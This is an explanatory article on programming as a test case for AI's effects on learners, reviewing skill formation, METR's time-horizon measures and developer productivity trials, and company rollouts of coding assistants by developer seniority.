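# Programming Education as a Test Case for AI's Effects on Learners

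## Why coding is singled out as a test of AI's effects on learners

Programming education teaches people to write, read and correct computer programs. It happens in schools, in introductory university courses (often called CS1), and at work, where experienced developers keep having to learn new languages and libraries (packages of ready-made code). The word "novice" covers both first-time programmers and working developers who are new to a library.

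Since late 2022, novices of both sorts have had access to large language models, AI systems that produce text, including program code, in reply to a typed request. These systems now write code well enough to help many professionals and to do a beginner's homework. Some researchers therefore regard programming as an especially good place to study what AI does to learners. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, call software engineering "an ideal testbed" for the question. By skill formation they mean what a worker learns while doing a task, which can be tested by checking whether the worker keeps the ability once the AI is gone.

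### How people learn to program

Most people learn to program by repeatedly writing a small program, running it, finding the cause of any error, fixing it and running the program again. Their first errors are usually syntax errors, such as a missing colon, which break the language's grammar and stop the program from running. According to *Designing for Novice Debuggers* (2025), many beginners struggle even with these because they cannot interpret the error messages. Errors of meaning, where the program runs but does the wrong thing, come later and are harder.

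Take an exercise from the early weeks of a course. Given a list of daily temperatures, count the days that were warmer than the day before. For the list 12, 15, 14, 18 the answer is 2. A beginner working in Python, a common first language, might write this:

```python
def warmer_days(temps):
    count = 0
    for i in range(len(temps)):
        if temps[i + 1] > temps[i]:
            count = count + 1
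    return count
```

The program goes through the list one position at a time and adds one to the count whenever the next day is warmer. It crashes at the last day because there is no next day, and Python shows the message "list index out of range". The beginner has to connect that message with the fact that four days contain only three day-to-day comparisons.

A beginner might try to fix this by comparing each day with the day before, using `temps[i] > temps[i - 1]`. The program now runs and returns 2, the right answer, but it still has a bug. In Python, position −1 means the last item of a list, so on the first day the program compares 12 with 18, the last temperature. This doesn't affect the count here because 12 is lower than 18, but with the falling list 18, 15, 14, 12, the program returns 1 instead of 0, with no error message. The beginner will find the bug only by trying a second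 list or working through the code by hand.

This episode involves the separate skills of writing, reading and debugging code. Writing is turning the task into code. Reading is working out what existing code does, as when the beginner follows the comparisons line by line. Debugging is finding out why a program fails and fixing it. Shen and Tamkin add a fourth skill, conceptual understanding, which here would include knowing how Python numbers the items in a list. Someone can be good at one and poor at another. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that learning to write code does not automatically teach someone to debug it. Novices get stuck between seeing a failure and forming an explanation they can test. They usually rely on simple tactics, such as tracing values by hand, printing them as the program runs, disabling a few lines, or making a small change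 to see what happens.

Suppose the learner instead pastes the exercise into a chat assistant, an AI that answers typed requests and leaves the user to place the code. It returns a correct function within seconds. This is delegation, as opposed to asking the AI for an explanation, and the learner may well hand in a better program than the one above. But the learner has no crash to investigate, doesn't have to notice that four days give three comparisons, and has no prompt to try a falling list. The learner may or may not read the finished program. Shen and Tamkin start from the hypothesis that generating code with AI is a shortcut to a finished task "without a pronounced learning stage".

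Asking AI only for the repair leaves more of the cycle to the student, but *Designing for Novice Debuggers* points out that the corrected version may differ so much from the student's own code that the student cannot see what to change.

### How well AI writes code now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by what it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The experts are professionals with about five years' experience on average. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

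By this measure AI has improved fast. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's newer evaluations of public models and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and that the update, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still growing exponentially.

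Older tests largely fail to distinguish between the best coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run programs and correct their own errors with little step-by-step direction. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes leading agents as at or near the ceiling on standard benchmarks, although six of them still differed by 33 percentage points on a set of 89 hard tasks in a computer terminal.

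A course exercise falls far below these limits. The temperature problem might take a beginner an evening and a professional a couple of minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily. A teacher who replaces a small exercise with a half-hour one therefore makes it barely harder for AI to solve.

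METR warns that the tasks behind its figures are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most paid work is messier. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America gives the example of models that had to design new AI evaluations, where METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. These limits are a good reason to doubt that AI can do a whole software job, but they give teachers little reassurance, because a typical beginner exercise is also self-contained and has clear criteria for success.

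### The argument in four claims

Shen and Tamkin chose software engineering because AI already raises engineers' productivity and because engineers still need competence wherever mistakes have serious consequences. A fuller version of the argument contains four claims, and evidence could count against any of them.

The first and safest of the four claims is that AI can complete the whole beginner exercise. The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and could produce full, correct code for both tasks, which involved a library that was new to working developers. Models have improved considerably since. The claim could still fail for larger projects in which students must decide what to build, and a course could shift more of its marks to such projects.

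A second reason is that experts gain from the same tool, so a ban would train students for work that no longer exists. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) cites a figure that 84% of developers use AI tools or plan to, and concludes that banning them from teaching is "neither realistic nor desirable". It pooled earlier studies and found a moderate average improvement in productivity, which was large in laboratory experiments and close to nothing in open-source projects. It is therefore unclear how much experts gain, and which ones. Professional use also does not settle how to teach, since a course could withhold AI for its first weeks and still prepare students for jobs that depend on it.

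Thirdly, the effects are measurable. A computer can run a student's program against test cases and mark it in seconds, and a coding platform can log every keystroke. Shen and Tamkin collected keystrokes, screen recordings and transcripts of what participants asked the AI. In their first pilot, the platform's records showed that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI had used it anyway, which their final answers would not have revealed. Students can also learn from such records. In *A "watch your replay videos" reflection assignment* (2025), students compared their own programming with and without AI, and one of them concluded that AI can be "extremely counterproductive" on code that is already strange.

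Studies can still be weak even when the instruments are good. Maier and colleagues screened 10,115 records on productivity and learning and found only ten studies that compared the exam results of learners taught with and without AI. Six were quasi-experiments, in which learners were not randomly assigned to groups. The researchers often did not control for how much the students used the AI.

Fourth, checking AI code requires the same skill that AI puts at risk. For example, the faulty temperature program gives the right answer on the obvious list, and a reviewer who does not know what position −1 means in Python would probably approve it. Maier and colleagues call this paradoxical, because critical evaluation and reasoning about code become more important at work while students who rely on AI may lose those skills. According to *Designing for Novice Debuggers*, AI tools also introduce new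 errors, which novices often fail to recognize.

The most important claim here is that people must check code and learn how by writing it, and it can be challenged in two ways. First, AI may come to do much of the checking. Coding agents already test and repair their own programs, and Shen and Tamkin themselves expect low-level writing, such as remembering exact command syntax, to matter less than designing whole systems. Somebody would still have to notice when a program runs without errors but does something nobody wanted, but that person might need to read very little code. Second, people may need to check code without having to learn how by writing it. If debugging is a separate skill, a course could teach it separately. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* describes BugSpotter, a tool that uses AI to generate faulty programs, which gives students practice with errors they would not meet if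 they delegated the coding to AI.

### Essays and mathematics

The main objection to this argument is that much of it also applies to other subjects. A chat assistant can write an entire school essay. Shen and Tamkin list studies that found professionals benefit from such assistants in consulting, legal question-answering and office writing. Software can log a writer's keystrokes as easily as a programmer's, and an editor who cannot write will have trouble judging a draft.

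Mathematics is even more similar to coding. AI can do the exercises, and a computer can check many of the answers. According to Newsroom America's summary, this is why reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in both coding and mathematics.

Programming still has one advantage as a test case because beginners can run a program alone and see at once whether it works. Students get that kind of feedback on a proof only if they write it in a proof checker's formal language, and they never get it on an essay. The cycle of writing, running and debugging is therefore faster and easier to observe than its counterparts in other subjects, so it is easier to see which step a learner skipped.

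Automatic checking makes learning to code easy to measure, but it has also helped make AI unusually strong at code, so results from coding may not carry over to other subjects. Effects on learners may well appear earlier and be larger in coding than in history or law, where a good answer is harder to define. In some subjects the effect may even be the opposite, since access to AI helped learning in one essay-writing experiment. Coding results are probably a better guide to how delegation harms learning, when it does, than to how much harm it will do in another subject.

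### Assisted and unassisted performance

Any such study has to separate assisted performance, which is how well someone does a task with AI, from unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does it without AI. Unassisted performance is the measure of learning. The distinction matters in practice. When Maier and colleagues tried to explain why studies of learning disagree, the only factor that helped was whether students could use AI in the exam itself.

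Students' scores during practice can differ from how much they learn. In a hypothetical randomized trial, 40 students learn to write loops, 20 of them randomly assigned to practice with an AI assistant and 20 without. The AI group averages 80 points out of 100 during practice, and the other group averages 70. A week later, all the students take a test without AI, and the AI group averages 60 while the other group averages 70. A researcher who measured only the practice session would have reported that AI helped.

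To compare results across tests with different scales, researchers convert such gaps into an effect size, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. If the SD is 20 points in both groups on both occasions, the effect of AI is (80 − 70) / 20 = +0.5 SD on assisted performance and (60 − 70) / 20 = −0.5 SD on unassisted performance. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.5 SD means that an average student from the AI group would outscore about 31% of the students who practiced without AI.

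This ratio is Cohen's d. Maier and colleagues use Hedges' g, which reduces d slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. With 20 students in each group, a d of 0.50 becomes a g of 0.49.

An effect size depends on the people in the study as well as on the tool. If the students had been more alike, with an SD of 10 points, the same ten-point gap would have been a full standard deviation. Effect sizes from a uniform group of professional developers and a mixed first-year class are therefore not strictly comparable, even when they are equal.

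Random assignment matters because learners who choose to use AI differ from those who do not. Shen and Tamkin describe a semester-long study by Poitras and colleagues in which students with less coding proficiency were more likely to seek AI help. Simply comparing users with non-users in such a class would make AI look harmful even if it had no effect.

The number of students also matters. With 20 in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the invented effect of −0.5 runs from about −1.1 to +0.1. This interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, so the AI might have done no harm. With 100 in each group, it would run from about −0.8 to −0.2.

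## Two trials of AI with experienced open-source developers

The case for letting students use AI rests partly on the claim that experts gain from it. METR, which also produced the time-horizon figures, has tested that claim in two trials with open-source developers, who work on projects whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. In the first trial, developers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. The second trial's results suggest a gain, but METR considers them unreliable, largely because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

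### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers typically had more than ten years' experience and had worked on their own project for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new code.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, in pieces of about two hours or less. They also forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers described the tasks before the toss, they could not save the easy ones for AI. The same people worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between people could not explain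 the result.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They usually recorded their screens. They sent the finished work to code review, in which another developer checks a change before it is added to the shared code. They then reported how long the task had taken, including corrections. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

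A simple comparison of average times gives 34% more time with AI. But chance had sent slightly harder tasks to the AI side, judging by the forecasts, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty with a regression, a formula fitted to all the tasks at once. In simplified form:

```
log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI)
```

The logarithms turn b into a proportional change. If b is 0.174, AI multiplies the time by e^0.174, or 1.19. This matches the trial's main result that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

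The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have forecast 76 minutes with AI and afterwards estimated 80, but the real time would have been 119. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they misjudged the effect of AI.

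Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a project that imitates much of a web browser, wrote an essay about his 19 tasks in the trial. He wondered whether the researchers had been unlucky, since one of his AI tasks took over four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes. But he had misjudged tasks in both directions, with and without AI, so he decided to trust the overall result. He found repetitive work more fun with AI because it became a game of getting the agent to do everything, but he did not think it was faster. People may well judge speed partly by effort, which would explain how a slower method can feel quicker.

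The trial had only 16 developers, so the slowdown is open to doubt. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed the result assuming that repeated trials would differ, as they do in medicine and economics. It estimated only a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed such developers on average. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is harder to doubt. Even at the favorable end of METR's confidence interval, tasks took 2% longer, while the developers believed afterward that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

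### Why the tasks took longer

Developers in the trial did not have to use AI, so any who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped, and it would then have made little difference to the average. Over-optimism about AI is therefore one of the explanations that Becker and colleagues considered. Of the 20 they examined, they found evidence for five, including over-optimism, evidence against six, and no clear evidence on the other nine. They warn that the sample was too small to test any of them firmly.

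The other four explanations concern the developers' extensive knowledge and the AI's limitations. Developers lost more time on the types of task they knew best and on those they could do from memory. The AI performed worse in large, complicated projects and sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. It also lacked information that nobody had written down. One developer explained that the model had no information about the data the code would process, so it had no basis for keeping a line that was needed for an unusual old case.

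The last explanation is that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and wasted much of the time they spent on the ones they rejected. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code himself. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, and all of them said they had to modify it. Denicola's agent ignored the style of neighboring files and got stuck on tasks as simple as putting file names in alphabetical order.

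The screen recordings also show that using AI took time. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they also had to write prompts.

Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they lost about as much time as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier, though the researchers could not determine whether this was so. After the trial 69% of them kept using Cursor, and one said that with AI he "didn't really think about some of the problems".

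An earlier trial had found the opposite, with freelance developers finishing a programming task 56% faster when they used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the difference from METR's result to task complexity. The freelancers wrote a basic web server, a small and clearly defined program, and AI models' training data probably includes many examples of one. Although it comes from a single exercise, the 56% figure was the most repeated productivity figure in the literature that *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviewed. It may be more relevant to teaching than METR's result, because a course exercise is far more like a basic web server than a bug in a million lines of code.

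### The trial that began in August 2025

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial. The 47 new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Developers again described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI.

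| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither group's result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts that present the new research as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The 18% figure is for the ten returning developers, and METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup has grown since early 2025.

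The main problem is selection bias, in which the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025, and a growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI. Those who refused expected the most from it. If their expectations were even roughly right, the trial lost the people with the largest gains, and its estimate of the speedup is too low.

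Among developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they left some tasks off their lists to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Withholding such tasks also makes the measured speedup too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI does nothing for six of them and cuts the other four to 25 minutes each, so the true saving is 30%. If the developer withholds three of those four, the remaining seven tasks show a saving of only 11%.

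METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. The cut probably made both problems worse by driving away developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and so lowered the estimate further. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the trial cannot separate the two effects.

Some developers abandoned tasks once they learned they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do without it. If they dropped the longest ones, the remaining tasks without AI were unusually quick, which again makes the gain from AI look smaller than it was.

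Errors in counting time could make AI look either slower or faster than it is. A developer who gives a task to an agent often works on something else until the agent finishes. AI looks slower if he logs the full time for both jobs, and faster if he logs only the time he spent typing requests and not the time he spent checking the result. Differences in quality could also skew the comparison in either direction, because some developers wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than under the other, so tasks that took the same time did not always involve the same amount of work.

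METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate the effect of the missing data. The pooled data showed a speedup of 6%, and 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour. When TFD assumed that half the sample was missing and resembled the most favorable cases in the data, the estimate rose to about 20%. TFD acknowledges that no such calculation can recover the missing data. For example, a task that AI shortened from 20 hours to two would be far outside what the calculation assumed.

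### Self-reported gains, and a newer kind of trial

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026 for *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026). The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

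Gains in speed and value can differ because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and finishes four documents and eight code changes. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a speedup of 50%. The gain in value lies in between, and depends on how much the extra code changes are worth.

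The gap grows when AI makes a task much faster. Someone may build an elaborate dashboard in an hour and correctly report that it would once have taken a week. They may still have gained very little, because nobody would have bothered to build it without AI.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public output, and the researchers were confident that both had overstated their gains.

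Respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That was in the middle of METR's first trial, when AI was slowing the developers down. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason to treat the 2026 figures with care. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on coding assistants, also found that studies of perceived productivity gave more positive results than objective measurements.

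In November 2026 METR piloted a study design that avoids asking anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time for the same problem, speeding up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times.

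With a fixed task, participants cannot hold back the jobs best suited to AI. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it compares two models and does not measure what AI adds to a person working alone. It also covers only one optimization problem. Still, the difference between the two models is large enough that it would be unwise to apply the 2025 slowdown to the tools students have now.

### What this means for learners

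Neither METR trial measured learning, since nobody tested the developers without AI afterwards. The trials do offer evidence about how well people judge a tool they are using. These developers knew their projects thoroughly, worked both with and without AI, and reported their own times, yet they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower. A student has less information about whether AI is helping her learn, because she can't time learning the way she can time a task. She finds out in an exam or at the next exercise she has to do alone. If developers can mistake ease for speed, students can probably mistake it for understanding. Course surveys in which students report that AI helped them are therefore weak evidence that it did.

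The experts also rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, which they could do because they already knew what the code should look like. A first-year student who receives a faulty but plausible answer to the temperature exercise may have no reason to reject it. She would probably finish sooner than she would alone, and a trial that timed her would record a gain. Because she checks less, she may get a larger speedup than an expert but also learn less.

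In the second trial, some experienced professionals turned down paid work, or held back part of it, to avoid programming by hand. One compared programming by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Teachers who assign practice without AI are asking students to do the same, usually for only a grade, and the students do not yet have the skills that these professionals could fall back on.

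Even in the first trial, the experienced developers sometimes worked with tools that were new to them. One had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change to a project's history. He estimated that the task would have taken him three more hours without AI, though the trial gives good reason to distrust such estimates. If he was right, he skipped three hours of working out how Git hooks behave, and METR had no reason to check whether he could write the next one without AI.

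## Company rollouts of coding AI: junior and senior developers

METR recruited only experienced developers, so its trials cannot show whether AI helps junior programmers more or less than senior ones. Companies employ both, and several have shared records from giving their staff AI coding tools. The earliest studies suggested that less experienced developers gained more, but they tested code completion, in which the AI suggests code as the developer types. The pattern may not hold for coding agents, where the developer mainly describes the task and checks the result.

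### Code completion, 2022 and 2023

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial run in May and June 2022 with 95 programmers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, 45 of whom were randomly given GitHub Copilot. Each programmer had to write a web server that passed 12 automatic tests. Pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour. In each group 35 people finished, taking 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. Copilot cut the average time by 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

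In a study of 70 people, Copilot saved less experienced programmers more time, about eight minutes for each year of experience they lacked. The evidence is weak because the researchers tested eight characteristics on this small group, which made a chance finding more likely. Even for a single test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time if experience made no difference, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The participants had six years of coding experience on average, so they weren't beginners.

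Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company randomly chose which developers got Copilot first. The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposed change that is reviewed before being added to the shared code. Across the three trials, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Only the Microsoft trial found a statistically significant increase by itself.

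The researchers had to estimate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of being offered it, because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Over the first 29 weeks, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9% and the share of developers using Copilot by about 18 percentage points on average. If the offer affected only people who took it up, their gain was about 3.9 / 0.18, or 22%. The 26% figure comes from the same reasoning, but with more weight on the weeks when use differed most between the groups.

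With Copilot, junior developers at Microsoft increased their output by 21% to 40%, depending on the measure, and senior developers by 7% to 16%. For pull requests, the gains were 40% and 7%, but even that gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Juniors were also slightly more likely to adopt Copilot. Developers who had completed fewer pull requests before the trial accepted more of its suggestions, 25.9% compared with 24.2%. The suggestions may have suited their work better, or these developers may have been less critical of them.

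The drop from 56% to 26% is larger than it looks, because finishing in 56% less time means doing about 2.3 times as much work in an hour. *Vibe Coding* reports that every later study of a broader group of developers found a smaller gain than the freelancers had.

### Agents at Microsoft

In early 2026 Microsoft gave engineers access to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Both run from the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers from January 5 to April 29. All three authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Other versions of Copilot had been available to the engineers for several years, so the study measures what command-line agents added.

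Only some engineers had access to Claude Code, so the researchers used Copilot CLI to study who would try an agent. Engineers in the two junior grades had 13% and 14% lower odds of trying it in a given week than mid-level engineers, and senior engineers one grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The gaps in probability are small. If a mid-level engineer had a 10% chance of trying the tool in a given week, a junior engineer's chance would be about 9% and a senior engineer's about 12%.

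Whether colleagues used the tool mattered far more than an engineer's grade. An engineer's odds of trying it roughly tripled when more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager were already using it. Engineers in their first year at Microsoft were a little more likely to try it than long-serving ones, so the juniors' reluctance doesn't seem to come from being new to the company.

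To estimate the effect on output, the researchers used data from engineers who never used agents to forecast how many pull requests the earliest adopters would have merged without them. Adopters merged 24% more than the forecast, and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without agents. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days, though they may have had easier tasks in those weeks.

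The second comparison showed the reverse of the adoption pattern. Mid-level engineers merged about 21% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use, and both more junior engineers and more senior managers gained more than that. By length of service, people in their first year had the largest estimated gain, but the researchers distrust that estimate because new employees usually produce more as they settle in, with or without AI.

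Some engineers instead expected senior developers to benefit more. In a survey of people who had attended a company training day on agents, one respondent called the tools "an especially good fit for experienced, senior developers", who can divide up a task and judge the result. The same respondent doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", would use the tools as effectively. Another worried about how junior colleagues would learn to recognize poor output. These comments could still be right, because the pull-request figures count a merged change the same whether or not its author understood it.

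### A company told to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, within a year. The company set no limits on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers active in a given month averaged 21 pull requests each before the order and 44 in April 2026, ten months after it.

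Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. If a developer's output rose 50% while those colleagues' output rose 20%, the method would put AI's effect at a 25% gain (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). By this method, AI had multiplied output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the doubling in output happened for all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell from the data how much of it came from AI.

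The researchers also estimated the gain for each grade of staff. In this company staff and principal engineers rank above senior ones.

| Grade | Developers | Rise in monthly pull requests when using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineers | 163 | 27% |
| Senior engineers | 110 | 42% |
| Staff engineers | 55 | 39% |
| Principal engineers | 16 | 38% |
| Managers | 42 | 86% |

The differences among the four grades of engineer are not statistically significant, so these figures do not show that juniors gained less. Managers probably gained so much because they had been writing little code. The table is better for comparing grades than for judging the size of the gain. Its method gives a 42% gain for all developers combined, but two stricter methods gave about 14% and 18%, and the 18% was not statistically significant.

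Gains varied much more with the amount of use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, productive people may simply use AI more. Developers gained 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and 12%, not statistically significant, in older ones. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on mature projects.

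Studies of GitHub differ on who benefits. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the commits, or saved bundles of edits, of more than 100,000 developers. After adopting agents that work alongside the developer, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. But activity is a poor measure of experience, because the least active developers made fewer than one public commit every two weeks, and some may be veterans who work mostly in private projects.

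According to He and colleagues, a 2026 *Science* paper by Daniotti and colleagues found the opposite, that gains went mostly to experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues used software to detect which public code AI had written. Demirer and colleagues report gains of 35% to 40% for Sarkar's study of coding agents and one other study, but do not break them down by experience.

The early finding that juniors gain most has held up at Microsoft but not clearly elsewhere. The juniors in these studies are professionals who have passed a hiring process, so none of the results are about first-year students.

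### Why checking may depend more on skill than producing

Both company studies measure output in pull requests, so the results depend partly on how strictly people reviewed those requests. At the company that ordered the doubling, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on 39% of changes before the order and on 21% by the end.

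Demirer and colleagues found a similar bottleneck on GitHub. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits but published only about 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. The researchers explain the gap by the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code from one stage and the human work at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. As an illustration, suppose that code and review matter equally at some stage:

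```
output = (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × review^(−3))^(−1/3)
```

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between code and review of 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. Output is 1 when code and review are both 1. If AI doubles the code and review stays the same, output rises only to 1.21. Even with unlimited code, it would not exceed 1.26.

Reviewers' skill matters as well as their number. In an invented example, two developers each give an agent 100 tasks, and the agent gets 80 of them right. The first developer catches 90% of the faulty results and lets 2 through, while the second catches 30% and lets 14 through. Before AI, the second developer might have struggled to write the code at all, and colleagues would have noticed. Now both start with the same code and differ only in how many of its faults they catch.

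A count of merged changes would favor the weaker reviewer. If neither developer rejects correct work, the first merges 82 changes straight away and sends 18 back, while the second merges 94 and so appears about 15% more productive. This could inflate the measured gains of less skilled developers in any study that counts pull requests, including the gains of junior engineers at Microsoft, although Microsoft's reviewers would presumably have caught some of the faults.

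Better AI would reduce the damage. If the agent got 95 tasks right instead of 80, the faulty changes that got through would fall to 0.5% of all tasks for the strong reviewer and 3.5% for the weak one. Heavier workloads could cancel this gain. If the strong reviewer had to check 200 tasks instead of 100, at the original rate of faults, and the rush cut the share of faults she catches from 90% to 60%, she would let 16 faulty changes through instead of 2.

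Some evidence suggests that experienced developers check agents' code more. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests by coding agents in open-source projects, with data up to August 2025. They compared core developers, roughly the most active fifth in each project, with the less active "peripheral" developers. Peripheral developers merged 19.1% of the agents' changes without running any automatic checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers. Core developers also edited the agent's code before accepting it more often, in 28.3% of cases compared with 23.5%.

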